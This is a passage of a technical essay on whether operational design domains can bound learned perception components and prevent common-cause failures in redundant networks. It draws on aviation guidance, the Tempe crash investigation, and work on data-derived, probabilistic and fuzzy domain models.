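Researchers at the German Aerospace Center read the guidance as strict. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems*, interpret it as requiring developers to demonstrate complete coverage of the ODD and prove that it contains no critical gaps. Torens and Gupta (2025) list mandatory supervision of environmental conditions during operation and a check that those conditions match the training distribution. If developers could do all this, they would have good counterparts to the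 type test and the installation limits.

The guidance is not yet law, but EASA is basing its formal rulemaking on this concept paper. EASA presents the objectives as a first set that anticipates future requirements, and they apply only to models whose parameters are frozen at the time of approval.

That rulemaking is unfinished. EASA proposed detailed specifications in November 2025 in response to the European Union's AI Act. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 and apply the general framework to the rules for particular areas of aviation. A paper that EASA prepared for a conference in September 2026 lists the first proposal among the agency's recent work but does not mention the second. According to EASA, the proposed third issue of the concept paper extends the guidance to more kinds of AI and to advanced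 automation, in which a human user may not be present.

SAE International and EUROCAE are jointly writing a more practical standard, ARP6983/ED-324. Kaakai and colleagues describe their own approach to the ODD as one of its cornerstones. Progress has been slow. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), slides for a meeting with the US Federal Aviation Administration, records about 1,800 comments from the first SAE ballot and a target publication date of June 2026. EUROCAE's web page for the working group, *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft and gives a new target of 31 December 2026.

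The first issue of the standard will cover only models trained in advance on labelled examples. Developers will not be able to use it for components that need an assurance level above C, the middle of aviation's five levels. That excludes the most critical components, for which protection against common-cause failure matters most. The restriction is sensible while the methods are new, but the standard will offer little support for relying on an ODD where nuclear plants rely on qualification.

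### "Qualification" in European space standards

The slides also describe a deployed model as either "correct and qualified" or "incorrect and not qualified". The European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS), in which space agencies and industry write common standards, also applied the term to machine learning. Its draft *Machine learning qualification handbook* (2023), issued for public review, had guidelines on qualifying data and on testing and qualifying complete systems.

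The title of ECSS's *Machine learning handbook* (2024) had changed by the time it came out in November 2024. The handbook also drops "qualification" from two chapter headings, replacing it in one with "verification and validation". A chart of standards from ECSS (2025) uses the same phrase, listing a standard on machine learning "software engineering, verification and validation".

In the draft, qualification meant showing that data and software were fit for a space mission, with no particular emphasis on redundant channels. Citing a white paper by the DEEL research project, the draft also noted difficulties in adopting classical strategies such as "redundancy with dissimilarity" for machine learning. Both versions exclude the most critical category of software. The shared word "qualification" is therefore poor evidence that space engineers expect ODD verification to prevent common-cause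 failure.

### Why an imperfect defence may be enough

Redundant networks can fail together on faded signs or reflective clothing even when every condition is within the ODD's stated limits. Defenders of the ODD can reply that qualified hardware can also fail together within its limits, and that this is no reason for plants to stop testing sensors in steam. The leaking Rosemount transmitters threatened several channels without any accident, and a technician can miscalibrate two sensors that would both survive steam.

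The reply is fair, and it lowers the standard of proof, because a verified ODD then only has to prevent enough joint failures to justify the effort. Suppose two detectors miss the same 100 pedestrians, 60 because of rain or darkness, which the ODD covers, and 40 for reasons it does not mention. If verification led the developers to fix the 60 failures, it would cut joint misses by more than half, about as much as the IEC checklist might credit to environmental testing. If only five of the 100 misses were due to rain or darkness, the same work would achieve very little.

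Nuclear engineers can be fairly sure that steam is one of the main threats, because they can calculate what a broken pipe would do to the room and they know what steam does to electronics. Developers of learned components cannot tell from an ODD specification what share of the failures common to both networks comes from the conditions it lists, so they need records of the inputs that both networks get wrong.

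## The case that a described domain does not bound a learned component

A sceptic would expect few of the inputs that make both networks fail to correspond to the conditions in the ODD. Ryan and McDermid (2024) explain why in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*. This short position paper contains no experiments and mainly concerns single models, but its reasoning also applies to redundant models.

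Ryan and McDermid, safety researchers at the University of York, start from equipment built for a range of temperatures. Suppose a sensor's range is 0 to 50 °C. Its designers choose materials that work across that range, heat acts directly on those materials, and a cheap thermometer shows when the room is too hot. The specification, the cause of failure and the check all concern temperature.

A pedestrian detector's input is an array of numbers, about 6.2 million for a colour image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels. Rain, shadows, murals and the pattern on a coat all reach the network only as changes in those numbers. A rain gauge reading of 5 mm per hour puts the imaginary city shuttle within its limit of 7.6 mm per hour, but it is weak evidence that the network can handle the next image.

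Another advantage of hardware is that a human operator, unlike a network, understands the operating environment in broadly the same way as the designers did and can act when the system leaves it.

### The argument and its weakest step

The argument goes roughly like this:

1. People write an ODD in human categories, such as rain, daylight and lane markings.
2. A network's errors depend on patterns in arrays of numbers, which need not follow those categories.
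3. Developers use the ODD to decide which data to collect and what to test.
4. Therefore, good results across the ODD can give false confidence that the network works throughout it.

It is hard to dispute that people write ODDs in human terms and that developers plan their tests around them, so the argument depends mostly on how far a network's errors depart from human categories.

Ryan and McDermid give the example of a photograph of street art on a building, which YOLOv5, a widely used object detector, labelled as a bus. The shuttle's ODD does not mention street art, and although its developers could add it, Ryan and McDermid expect such additions to "plug a few more holes" at best. One photograph shows that such errors can happen, but not how often.

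In *Milestone Determination for Autonomous Railway Operation*, Hunter, McDermid and colleagues (2025) used a requirement from British driver handbooks that a signal be perceivable for 4 to 8 seconds before the train passes it, which at 125 mph means 220 to 440 metres. They trained a detector on a public railway data set and tested it on images of green signals 400 metres away, where a signal covers only a handful of pixels. It produced no valid detection. This was a minimal check, and better training images might solve the problem, but the detector failed at a viewing distance that suits a driver.

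A third case comes from a simulated robot that learned by trial and error to visit numbered tiles while avoiding obstacles. In *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026) used language models to design difficult layouts for it. In one layout, which had a dense cluster of obstacles near the start, the robot had 144 collisions in 50 runs. A revised version had fewer obstacles there, to leave a clear corridor. Collisions fell to 89, but the robot ran out of time in 15 runs instead of 2, and its average score dropped from −42.9 to −105.8. The layouts may have differed in other ways too, but the robot performed worse overall on the one that should have been easier.

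These examples make the mismatch plausible but do not show that it is usual. Darkness and heavy rain hide pedestrians from cameras, so some errors will follow the human categories. Ryan and McDermid warn that developers should not assume that the conditions that are difficult for people, such as fog, are also the ones that are difficult for the network.

### The Tempe collision

Ryan and McDermid's more serious example is the death of a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. A test vehicle that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system hit a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, published its investigation in 2019. Its findings make it possible to compare Uber's limits for testing in the area with the conditions at the time:

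| Condition | Uber's limit | At the crash |
|---|---|---|
| Route | Premapped test routes | On a premapped 11.2-mile loop |
| Speed | Up to 45 mph | Just under 45 mph as the car approached |
| Weather | No heavy rain or snow | Dry |
| Road surface | No accumulated snow | Dry |
| Lighting | No limit | Night, with street lighting |

Every stated condition held, and Uber's test vehicles had already driven the route about 50,000 times. The radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, and the system first classified her as a vehicle. Over the next few seconds it switched repeatedly between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and it never identified her as a pedestrian.

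The misclassification fits Ryan and McDermid's argument, but it was only part of what went wrong. Uber had designed the system to discard an object's tracking history whenever its classification changed, so the software repeatedly lost the evidence that the pedestrian was moving across the road. The system also could not treat a pedestrian away from a crosswalk as intending to cross. When it finally detected an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had included to avoid reacting to false alarms. The human operator, whose job was to intervene, had been streaming a television show on her phone. Better recognition might have prevented the crash, but so might different choices about tracking and braking.

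The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians, but Uber switched it off during automated driving because the two systems' radars might interfere. Thatcham Research, a British organisation, later recreated the crash on a closed course with a standard Volvo of the same model and year. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly before hitting it. The input that defeated Uber's system inside its stated domain would therefore probably have affected the Volvo system less. In the IIHS tests, by contrast, a Honda and a Mazda both failed to slow for a dummy with reflective strips. Redundant systems may or may not share a failure inside the domain, and the domain's list of conditions is not enough to tell which.

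After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency so that both systems could run together.

### Why a complete description is an odd thing to demand

Developers often choose machine learning because they cannot write down what the component should do. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) examines this problem in the main functional safety standard for road vehicles, which assumes that developers can fully specify a component's behaviour and check each stage of the design against the specification. But nobody has a complete set of rules for recognising a pedestrian. Drawing on earlier work, the paper suggests that such perception tasks may be "inherently unspecifiable", because people learn categories like "pedestrian" partly from examples. A training set provides examples of pedestrians but can never include them all.

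EASA requires a complete description of the conditions in which a learned component will operate, which seems strange if developers turned to learning because they could not describe the task.

An operator can limit a shuttle to one district in daylight without defining a pedestrian, because describing the conditions for a task is different from describing the task. The distinction becomes less clear when a property of the pedestrian affects the network's performance. Reflective clothing, for example, is part of what the network has to recognise, but it is also a condition under which recognition may fail. A complete operational design domain would have to include every such property, and finding them all requires much of the knowledge that the developers lacked in the first place.

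In *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events?*, Koopman and Fratrik (2019) draw on several autonomous vehicle projects to compile a long list of factors that developers may need to address, including blue stop signs, funeral processions, street dining and insects smashed against a sensor. They call the list "almost certainly incomplete" and warn that a combination of factors can cause a dangerous result even if developers have dealt with each factor separately.

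Partial descriptions are still possible. Salay and colleagues suggest a rule that pedestrians are less than 9 feet tall, which would filter out some false detections. For functions that need the highest levels of safety, they doubt that better training data alone can make errors rare enough, so they recommend fault tolerance, such as redundant pedestrian recognisers with different models and training sets. Disagreement between the recognisers then reveals a possible error, but if both miss the same person, they agree and the error goes undetected. Redundancy is supposed to compensate for an incomplete specification, but redundant networks may fail together on the inputs that the specification omits.

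### An unclear edge and shared failures inside it

The two main objections to the ODD are that its boundary is vague and that redundant components can fail together inside it. Critics often conflate these objections, but a more precise boundary would not prevent the shared failures.

Two recent papers from York address operation near or beyond the ODD boundary. In *Fuzzifying the Operational Design Domain*, Proma, Bin Firoz and colleagues (2026) study drones in underground mines, where they consider it practically impossible to ensure safety by exhaustive testing alone. Their method uses fuzzy logic, so a tunnel can be partly "narrow" or partly "dark". In *Formally Guaranteed Control Adaptation for ODD-Resilient Autonomous Systems*, Vazquez Flores, Imrie and colleagues (2026) adapt a system's probabilistic models to situations outside the ODD, with numerical guarantees. Both approaches could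 make a system safer in these situations, but neither is aimed at two perception networks that fail on the same image in ordinary conditions.

An experiment by Dario and colleagues nearly removes the uncertainty about the domain's edge. They trained a small version of YOLOv5 to find runways in synthetic images and used the six ranges from Cappi and colleagues' landing aid as its ODD. They had the exact values for every image, so their monitor could identify precisely which images lay inside those ranges.

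The network made errors on 20.2% of the 2,212 test images. After the monitor had rejected every image outside the ODD, errors on the remaining images still amounted to 15.6% of the full set, more than three-quarters of all errors. Calculated from the published figures, the network's error rate was about 22.4% on images outside the ODD and 19.6% on those inside it. In this experiment, an exact boundary did little to separate difficult images from easy ones.

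The error rates are high partly because Dario and colleagues required the predicted box to match the true one closely. They also tested only one network, so their results do not show how often two would fail together. If a second network also made errors on 19.6% of the images inside the ODD, the pair might fail together on anywhere from 0% to 19.6% of those images, and knowing exactly where the ODD's edge lies would not narrow that range. If the failures were independent, the figure would be about 3.8%.

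The gaps inside the domain have different causes, which matter for redundancy. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, draw the trained model as a region that covers only part of the ODD and has holes in it. They illustrate this with a traffic-sign detector for European cars, whose ODD excludes Chinese signs. The detector may never learn a rare European sign, even though it is inside the ODD, because it appears in very few training images. The detector may also fail to learn a sign because its developers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score.

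Two teams are quite likely to share the gap left by the rare sign, since it is rare for everyone who collects images on European roads. Gaps from training settings may differ more between teams, although two teams that pursue the same overall score could neglect the same signs. Developers could collect more pictures of rare signs if they know which signs to look for. A more precise limit on rainfall would not help with either kind of gap.

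### Insufficient or useless?

Ryan and McDermid retain the ODD in their process. Developers first use the human-written version to design the component, then examine the trained network to find where its actual domain differs. In *The Safety of Autonomy* (2024), McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, including Ryan, take a similar view of safety engineering in general, holding that autonomy "does not subvert existing safety processes", although engineers must supplement them.

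The position paper makes a stronger claim, that further work on the ODD may take more effort than it is worth and may even do harm by creating false confidence. Whether it does harm depends largely on how developers choose their test data. If they draw a representative sample from the shuttle's real operation, as Pai assumes, failures on murals and unusual clothing count in proportion to how often they occur, whether or not the ODD mentions them. But if they fill a quota for each combination of rain and lighting with staged scenes in which every pedestrian wears a dark coat, they can cover every row of the specification without testing a single reflective outfit. The false confidence then comes from treating the list of conditions as a substitute for a sample.

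The ODD is also useful for collecting data. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* points out that developers can write requirements for a data set even when they cannot fully specify the component's behaviour, and *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) proposes such a requirement for the training, validation and test data. Dario and colleagues checked an existing set of 12,212 training images against their written ODD, found that only 64% were inside it, and removed the rest before training. Koopman and Fratrik make a similar case for their own incomplete list, which they say keeps developers from overlooking factors that others already know to be important.

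An ODD also assigns responsibility, which examining a neural network cannot do. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) gives the example of a robot that can physically navigate a crowded hospital corridor but is not allowed to enter it at certain hours under hospital rules. *SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026) adapts the concept to software that defends computer networks, defining which actions the software is authorized to take and conditions that auditors can check. In Tempe, Uber's software prevented the operator from starting automated driving away from a mapped route but left the operator responsible for observing the weather limits. Assigning responsibility gives someone a reason to find out whether two neural networks will fail together, but it does not make them less likely to do so.

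The ODD is therefore worth having, and Ryan and McDermid's argument succeeds against the narrower claim that a network that has passed tests in each listed condition will work wherever those conditions hold. Environmental qualification comes closer to supporting the equivalent claim about a sensor exposed to steam.

Ryan and McDermid would focus on examining the trained network itself. They would retrain it only if a gap poses a severe risk and no other part of the system can handle it more effectively, partly because retraining can change the network's actual domain and force engineers to revise the safety analysis. They are unsure how feasible this examination is, since someone has to translate the network's internal representation into terms a safety engineer can use. The 2026 work on the simulated robot takes a step toward such a translation by grouping failures under readable descriptions,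 such as "dense clusters of obstacles near the agent's starting point". But those descriptions come from the language model that designed the layouts, so they may not capture what made the robot fail.

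## The case for qualifying a measured domain

Ryan and McDermid criticise domains that people write down. Developers could instead measure the domain, either by drawing its boundary around recorded operating conditions or by estimating how often each combination of conditions occurs. They would then qualify redundant networks for the measured domain rather than a list of ranges.

Nuclear engineers already do something similar when they calculate the conditions at each sensor's location. The shuttle's rain limit, by contrast, comes from an international standard, and the developers can't learn from it which kinds of rain, light and traffic occur together in the shuttle's district.

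### Rain and darkness together

Suppose the shuttle's developers have 10,000 records of its operating conditions, all within the ODD, and sort them by rain and light:

| | Rain up to 5 mm per hour | Rain of 5 to 7.6 mm per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 7,502 | 498 |
| Night | 1,998 | 2 |

A fifth of the records were made at night, and a twentieth have rain above 5 mm per hour. If rain and darkness were independent, about 100 records would have both, but only two do. Suppose it rains at 7 mm per hour one evening while the street lights provide 22 lux at the crosswalks.

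If neither pedestrian detector has been trained on images of wet nights, both may miss the same person, even when the list of ranges allows the shuttle to drive. Here it does, because the rain, at 7, is below the limit of 7.6 and the lighting, at 22, is above the minimum of 20. The data may also look adequate when each condition is checked separately, since there are 500 records of the heavier rain and 2,000 of darkness.

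The developers could add a rule against the combination, much as *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* rules out a stationary aircraft at 15,000 feet, but they would first have to think of the combination.

### Drawing the boundary around the data

Experts can often give the range of a single condition, but some interactions between conditions, especially those involving weather, are "almost impossible to define beforehand". *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) gives this as its reason for deriving the ODD from records.

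Their software, autoSAFE, needs records of conditions that belong in the domain and, if available, of conditions that do not. Developers also supply the resolution of their measurements and decide what share of genuine in-domain conditions the software may wrongly reject. It then works as follows:

1. It sets aside some in-domain records at random, for use in the last step.
2. It merges records that are identical at the resolution of the measurements, so an hour parked at one stop does not count as many separate pieces of evidence. The records that remain are the anchor points.
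3. It places a bell-shaped curve around each anchor point. For a new condition x, the curve around anchor i has the value αᵢ(x) = exp(−rᵢ²/2), where rᵢ is the distance from the anchor in units of the curve's width.
4. It combines the N curves into a single score between 0 and 1, the affinity: α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x))(1 − α₂(x)) … (1 − α_N(x)).
5. If a condition that the developers have marked as outside the domain scores too high, it repeatedly narrows the curve that contributes most until the score falls below a set limit.
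6. It uses the records from the first step to choose a threshold. With 999 of them and a permitted rejection rate of 1%, the threshold is the tenth-lowest score. A new condition is inside the domain if it scores at least that much.

The widths depend on how closely the records are packed. With 10,000 anchor points, the widest curves are about three times the median distance between nearest neighbours. Isolated points get much narrower curves. If a point's nearest neighbour is five median distances away along one condition, its curve is about a twelfth of the maximum width in that direction, so a lone record adds very little of its surroundings to the domain.

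Suppose the wet evening is three curve widths from each of the two wet-night records. Each record contributes exp(−4.5), or about 0.011, and together they give an affinity of about 0.022. The other records are too far away to add much. The thresholds in the aircraft tests described below were about 0.99, so with a similar threshold the shuttle would stop.

The permitted rejection rate is an average over all conditions. Wet nights make up 0.02% of the records, so the software could reject all of those records and still stay well within a limit of 1%.

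### Tests on aircraft collision avoidance

Christensen and colleagues tried the method on data for two experimental collision avoidance systems, a vertical one that advises pilots to climb or descend and a horizontal one that advises them to turn. Earlier research had defined both systems' domains as ranges, so the team could compare its results with those. They used 622,110 records for the vertical system and 385,925 for the horizontal one, and scored a million test conditions for each.

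With a permitted rejection rate of 10%, more than 99% of the conditions that autoSAFE accepted were inside the known domain. But it accepted only 59% of the test conditions inside the vertical system's domain and 46% of those inside the horizontal system's. Christensen and colleagues attribute this to the recorded flights, which did not cover large parts of the known domains. Half of the test conditions were spread evenly over slightly widened ranges, so these percentages do not mean that the software would reject half of ordinary flying.

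Another test closely resembles the wet night. The team removed every vertical record in which the aircraft were within 300 feet of each other in altitude and at most eight seconds from their closest approach. They then checked whether the software would exclude that missing combination. A convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that encloses all the remaining records, wrongly included 54.7% of the held-out points from the gap. autoSAFE wrongly included 4.2%, and only 0.55% when the team supplied records from the gap as conditions to exclude. This is good evidence that a data-derived boundary can exclude a missing combination that separate ranges would include.

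The method is less accurate when conditions are strongly correlated, because its curves can stretch along each condition but not diagonally. In a synthetic test with a narrow diagonal domain and 100 anchor points, the overlap between the derived and true regions was only 17–19% of their combined area. Allowing the curves to tilt increased the overlap to 24–26%. Adding data helped much more, increasing it to 74–81% with 1,000 points and no tilting.

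The aircraft systems base their advice on at most seven quantities, and the same quantities define the region. This removes much of the mismatch between human categories and network inputs that worries Ryan and McDermid, but the mismatch would return with the shuttle because it uses cameras.

### Giving each combination a probability

A data-derived boundary separates permitted conditions from forbidden ones. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) focuses more on how often each condition occurs, because a network's measured accuracy depends on the mix of test cases. In Wiesbrock's example, a classifier recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Its measured accuracy is 94% on a test set of 900 cats and 100 dogs, 86% when those numbers are reversed, and 90.7% at Germany's actual ratio of about four cats to three dogs.

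Wiesbrock's model is a probabilistically extended ontology, or PEON. The ontology is a structured list of the things that can occur in the domain and their properties, such as signals, roads and classes of rainfall. These things and properties divide the domain into classes of situations, and the PEON gives each class a probability.

Nobody could write down a probability for every combination of conditions, so the modeller starts with the distribution of each condition separately, called its marginal distribution, using sources such as meteorological tables. For the shuttle, the marginal probabilities might be 20% for night and 5% for rain above 5 mm per hour. These figures only loosely limit how often the two occur together, since wet nights could make up anything from 0% to 5% of operation.

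Mathematicians call any joint distribution that preserves the given marginals a coupling. The modeller narrows down the choice of coupling by describing how the conditions are related:

- **Logical rules** exclude a combination, such as snow in hot weather.
- **Functional relationships** link conditions through a curve, such as temperature rising towards midday. An algorithm looks for the coupling that keeps temperatures as close to the curve as the marginals allow. This is an optimal transport problem, in which the aim is to turn one distribution into another while moving probability as short a distance as possible.
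- **Noise** loosens a relationship, so that fog can still occur when the sun is high. With a great deal of noise, the conditions become independent.

The modeller can also add influences that several conditions share, such as season, which affects both snowfall and the height of the sun. Algorithms then use these inputs to compute a Bayesian network, a graph in which the probabilities for each condition depend on the conditions before it.

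The software draws a test case by working through the graph. It might choose a season first, then a time of day, then a class of rainfall using the probabilities for that season and time. The result is an abstract case such as "night, rain of 5 to 7.6 mm per hour". The software then picks a random value within each class, such as 7 mm per hour, and a simulator can turn the completed case into an image.

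Wiesbrock also gives a formula for how many cases to draw. If the failure probability must be below p₀ and the developers expect it to be p, they need

n ≥ [a√(p(1 − p)) + b√(p₀(1 − p₀))]² / (p₀ − p)²

where a and b depend on the accepted risks of failing a good system and passing a bad one. Both are about 1.645 if each risk is 5%. With p₀ at one in 1,000 and p at half that, the developers need about 31,500 cases. To test a redundant pair directly against a limit of one joint failure in a million, they would need about 31.5 million, which is realistic only in simulation.

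The number of wet nights in the test depends on where the developers get their probabilities. If they use the shuttle's own records, 10,000 test cases will include about two wet nights. But suppose the local weather service finds that 30% of the harder rain falls during the shuttle's night hours. Wet nights then have a probability of 5% × 30%, or 1.5%, and the same test would include about 150.

The distribution determines how much a wet night counts in the test result, not whether the shuttle may drive on one. For a redundant pair, the effect can be large. If each network independently misses half of all pedestrians on wet nights, these nights add 50 joint misses per million pedestrians when the distribution gives them a probability of 0.02%, and 3,750 when it gives them 1.5%.

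Some experimental evidence supports matching the mix of conditions in a test set to the mix in the domain. Wiesbrock and Großmann (2024), in *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems*, tested a network that classifies pedestrian attributes and had a stated accuracy of about 95.5%. Test sets that covered the combinations of conditions evenly gave a clearly different figure. Matching the marginal distributions brought the result much closer to the stated accuracy, and modelling the dependencies brought it closer still. Marginals estimated from web statistics and the researchers' own experience worked about as well as those counted from the data set.

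However, the test images came from the training data, so the experiment shows only that a realistic mix can reproduce the developer's own figure. The 2026 report demonstrates the modelling on a simple railway and leaves for later both a detailed trial on a specific AI system and a comparison with conventional testing.

### Gaps in the records

The two wet-night records could mean that hard rain seldom falls at night in the district, or that the test drivers stopped driving when it did. The records are the same in both cases, so autoSAFE would draw the same boundary.

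This error is at least cautious. If the networks never learned about wet nights because the records included none, stopping the shuttle avoids a shared failure that the list of ranges would permit. Christensen and colleagues also point out that low affinities reveal gaps in coverage, which developers can try to fill.

Caution is less helpful when a system has to work in an emergency. A domain based only on a nuclear plant's operating records would leave out the steam from a pipe break if the plant has never had one. If a collision avoidance system's records contained few near-collisions, its measured domain could exclude the situations the system is meant to handle.

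The method also does not help with a condition that nobody recorded. If the shuttle's records contain rain and light but not clothing, a pedestrian in reflective strips on a dry night will appear to be in a well-covered part of the domain. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested how the method performs under a shift between development and operation, or with misgrouped records.

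To find gaps in the training data, Wiesbrock proposes estimating the probability of each condition from other sources and comparing it with that condition's share of the data. If wet nights had an estimated probability of 1.5% but made up 0.02% of the data, the comparison would show that there were too few of them. Developers can also reweight existing test results to match the estimated probabilities, but two wet-night tests would then have to stand for 150, and Wiesbrock warns that reweighting changes the statistical significance. Wiesbrock argues that any approximation of the real distribution is better than none. That is reasonable for average accuracy but riskier for joint failures, which may come mostly from a few rare combinations whose probabilities are the hardest to estimate.

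### Whether people can read the result

An operator can compare a rain gauge reading with a limit of 7.6 mm per hour, but not with the 622,110 overlapping curves in Christensen and colleagues' representation. They still describe it as interpretable. The same records always produce the same region, whatever their order, and the gradual fall in affinity could trigger warnings before the system leaves its domain. They avoided neural-network detectors partly because such a detector would need its own ODD.

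Reproducibility is useful to a regulator, who could rerun the calculation and get the same answer, but it would not provide a short account of when the shuttle will stop. Christensen and colleagues intend the method to support ODDs written by experts, not to replace them, and an operator would probably need at least a written summary alongside the measured region.

A PEON is easier to read. Wiesbrock presents it as a diagram that customers and auditors can follow without technical training, and they can check its stated probabilities against public statistics. The joint probabilities are less visible because an algorithm computes them from short notes on the diagram, such as "linear". An auditor still has to run the software to find the model's probability of a wet night.

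### Where data exist and where the network works

The most serious objection is that a network can perform poorly even on inputs that are highly probable or densely recorded. Dario and colleagues use "model scope" for the inputs on which a particular network is accurate enough, and they distinguish it from both the ODD and the training distribution. Two redundant networks each have their own model scope, and both may be inaccurate on the same inputs even where data are plentiful.

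Christensen and colleagues concede that their region shows where operational data are dense, not which conditions are safe, and that an unsafe condition that appears in the records stays inside it. They leave safety within the region to separate assurance work and offer the region as one piece of evidence in a larger safety case. In environmental qualification terms, autoSAFE could replace the calculation of a sensor's service conditions, but not the steam test.

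*Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* instead defines the ODD by safety, as the conditions in which using the learned component does not endanger the system. It proposes learning a monitor that predicts when the system is about to leave those conditions. This is closer to what a redundant system needs, but the monitor is itself a learned component, which is the complication Christensen and colleagues wanted to avoid.

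Wiesbrock accounts for the system's performance through the "uniformity hypothesis", under which the modeller should keep dividing the classes until the system is about equally likely to fail on any case within a class. If a detector fails on people wearing reflective strips, "dry night" is too broad and has to be divided by clothing. Wiesbrock admits that doing this systematically is hardly possible with realistic resources, and recommends making the model as detailed as practical. The modeller also needs a way to find out that clothing affects detection.

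## Whether the edge of the domain can be specified and detected

A sensor qualified for steam works whether or not anything detects the steam. The shuttle's two pedestrian detectors, however, may both miss the same person outside the ODD's limits, so something has to detect when conditions pass a limit and stop the shuttle.

Critics use "fuzzy" to describe three different problems with the edge of an ODD: its terms are vague, a vehicle cannot measure some of its conditions, and performance declines gradually. Hardware engineers have an answer to each problem, but not all of their answers apply to learned components.

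### Vague terms

Developers can define vague conditions such as "heavy rain" with numbers. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) does this for an automated valet parking system, with limits that follow AVSC guidance. Rain is light below 2.5 mm per hour, moderate up to 7.7 mm per hour and heavy above that. Fog has five levels, ranging from visibility of more than 1,610 metres to less than 60 metres.

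The word "significantly" in the US rule on nuclear equipment is vague too, but it does little harm because engineers then calculate the actual conditions.

A numerical limit is only as reliable as the evidence for it, however many decimal places it has. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance also refine their limits with decision trees, which learn yes-or-no rules from simulated drives. For one combination of light, fog and sun angle, the published rules put every speed above 43.79 km/h outside the domain. Another rule for the same combination contradicts this by putting speeds above 56.64 km/h inside the domain if the rain is below a certain rate.

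### Conditions the vehicle cannot measure

A technician can put a thermometer in an equipment cabinet and compare the reading with the limit. The shuttle's ODD requires 20 lux at crosswalks, but a light meter on the roof measures the light at the shuttle, not at the crosswalk ahead. Glare is even harder to measure because it depends on the height of the sun, the direction of the street and the dirt on the windscreen.

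The landing aid that Dario and colleagues studied has the same difficulty. Its written ODD requires a suitable aircraft position and clear daylight without fog or rain. Their monitor checked only the aircraft's position and orientation, because the image set had no weather data. A foggy image would therefore pass if the aircraft was in the right place.

Some sensors have guarantees that depend on such conditions. Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025), in *ScenicProver*, describe an emergency braking system that uses the median of three measurements of the distance to the car ahead, from a laser sensor, a radar and a learned camera system. The laser sensor's manufacturer guarantees its accuracy only when there is no rain or snow, the radar's guarantee holds only if the car ahead is wide enough, and the camera system has no guarantee. When both guarantees hold, at least two measurements are close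 to the truth, so the median is too, whatever the camera system reports. This is about as close as a system with a learned component comes to the confidence engineers have in a qualified sensor. In rain the proof no longer applies, and Vin and colleagues rely on simulation tests instead.

Developers could use another learned component to recognise the conditions. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (2026) explores this using terms from ISO 34503 and vision-language models, which can describe an image in words. This could make up for missing instruments, but if the model uses the same camera as the pedestrian detectors, a dirty lens could affect both the detectors and the check on them.

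### Performance with no edge

With a limit of 7.6 mm of rain per hour, the shuttle drives at 7.5 mm and stops at 7.7 mm, although its detectors will work almost equally well at both rates. *Safe Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2023) cites an experiment in which an object detector got worse as raindrops built up on the windscreen.

Dario and colleagues added artificial fog to their test images at three strengths. The network made errors on 20.2% of the original images and on 24.2%, 26.1% and 29.3% of the foggy ones. These figures don't show where the domain should end, so developers have to set the edge by deciding what error rate they will accept.

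Hardware often has no sharp edge either, and margins in qualification tests help compensate for that. Developers can add a margin for fog too, because denser fog is nearly always worse.

### Graded membership

The fuzzy logic that Proma and colleagues apply to mine tunnels can also make a limit on rain gradual. *Fuzzy Interpretation of Operational Design Domains in Autonomous Driving* (Salvi, Weiß and colleagues, 2022) divides the ODD into small fragments, called μODDs, and lets the vehicle adapt its driving smoothly as it passes from one to another.

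Suppose the shuttle may travel at 40 km/h in moderate rain and 20 km/h in heavy rain. Let m be the degree to which a rain rate r, in mm per hour, counts as moderate. It is 1 up to a rate of 5 and 0 from 10 upwards, and in between

m = (10 − r)/5

The rain counts as heavy to the degree 1 − m, and the permitted speed is 40m + 20(1 − m):

| Rain (mm per hour) | Moderate | Heavy | Speed (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
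| 5 | 1 | 0 | 40 |
| 7.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 30 |
| 7.7 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 29.2 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 20 |

A sharp limit at 7.6 would halve the speed between the two middle rows, while the graded version lowers it by 0.8 km/h. Measurement errors also matter less with the graded version, because a rain gauge that is wrong by 1 mm per hour makes the speed wrong by at most 4 km/h.

Salvi and colleagues tested their approach in simulations of one vehicle following another through changing weather. They report that it handled the changes safely and made better use of the vehicle's abilities. *Safety Implications of transitioning through ODDs*, an article from Fraunhofer IKS, where several of them worked, explains why the transition itself can be dangerous. When rain starts, a following distance that was safe on a dry road may suddenly be too short. The vehicle then has to calculate whether it could still stop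 if the car in front braked hard, and how long it would need to restore a safe distance. If the results are not good enough, it should carry out a fail-safe manoeuvre.

The edge can also move after deployment. Salvi, Weiss and Trapp (2024), in *Online Identification of Operational Design Domains of Automated Driving System Features*, use fuzzy methods and operating data to find where a feature meets its requirements. In a case study of a lane-change assistant, they report a 55% improvement in "scalability", which allowed them to use the feature in a broader ODD.

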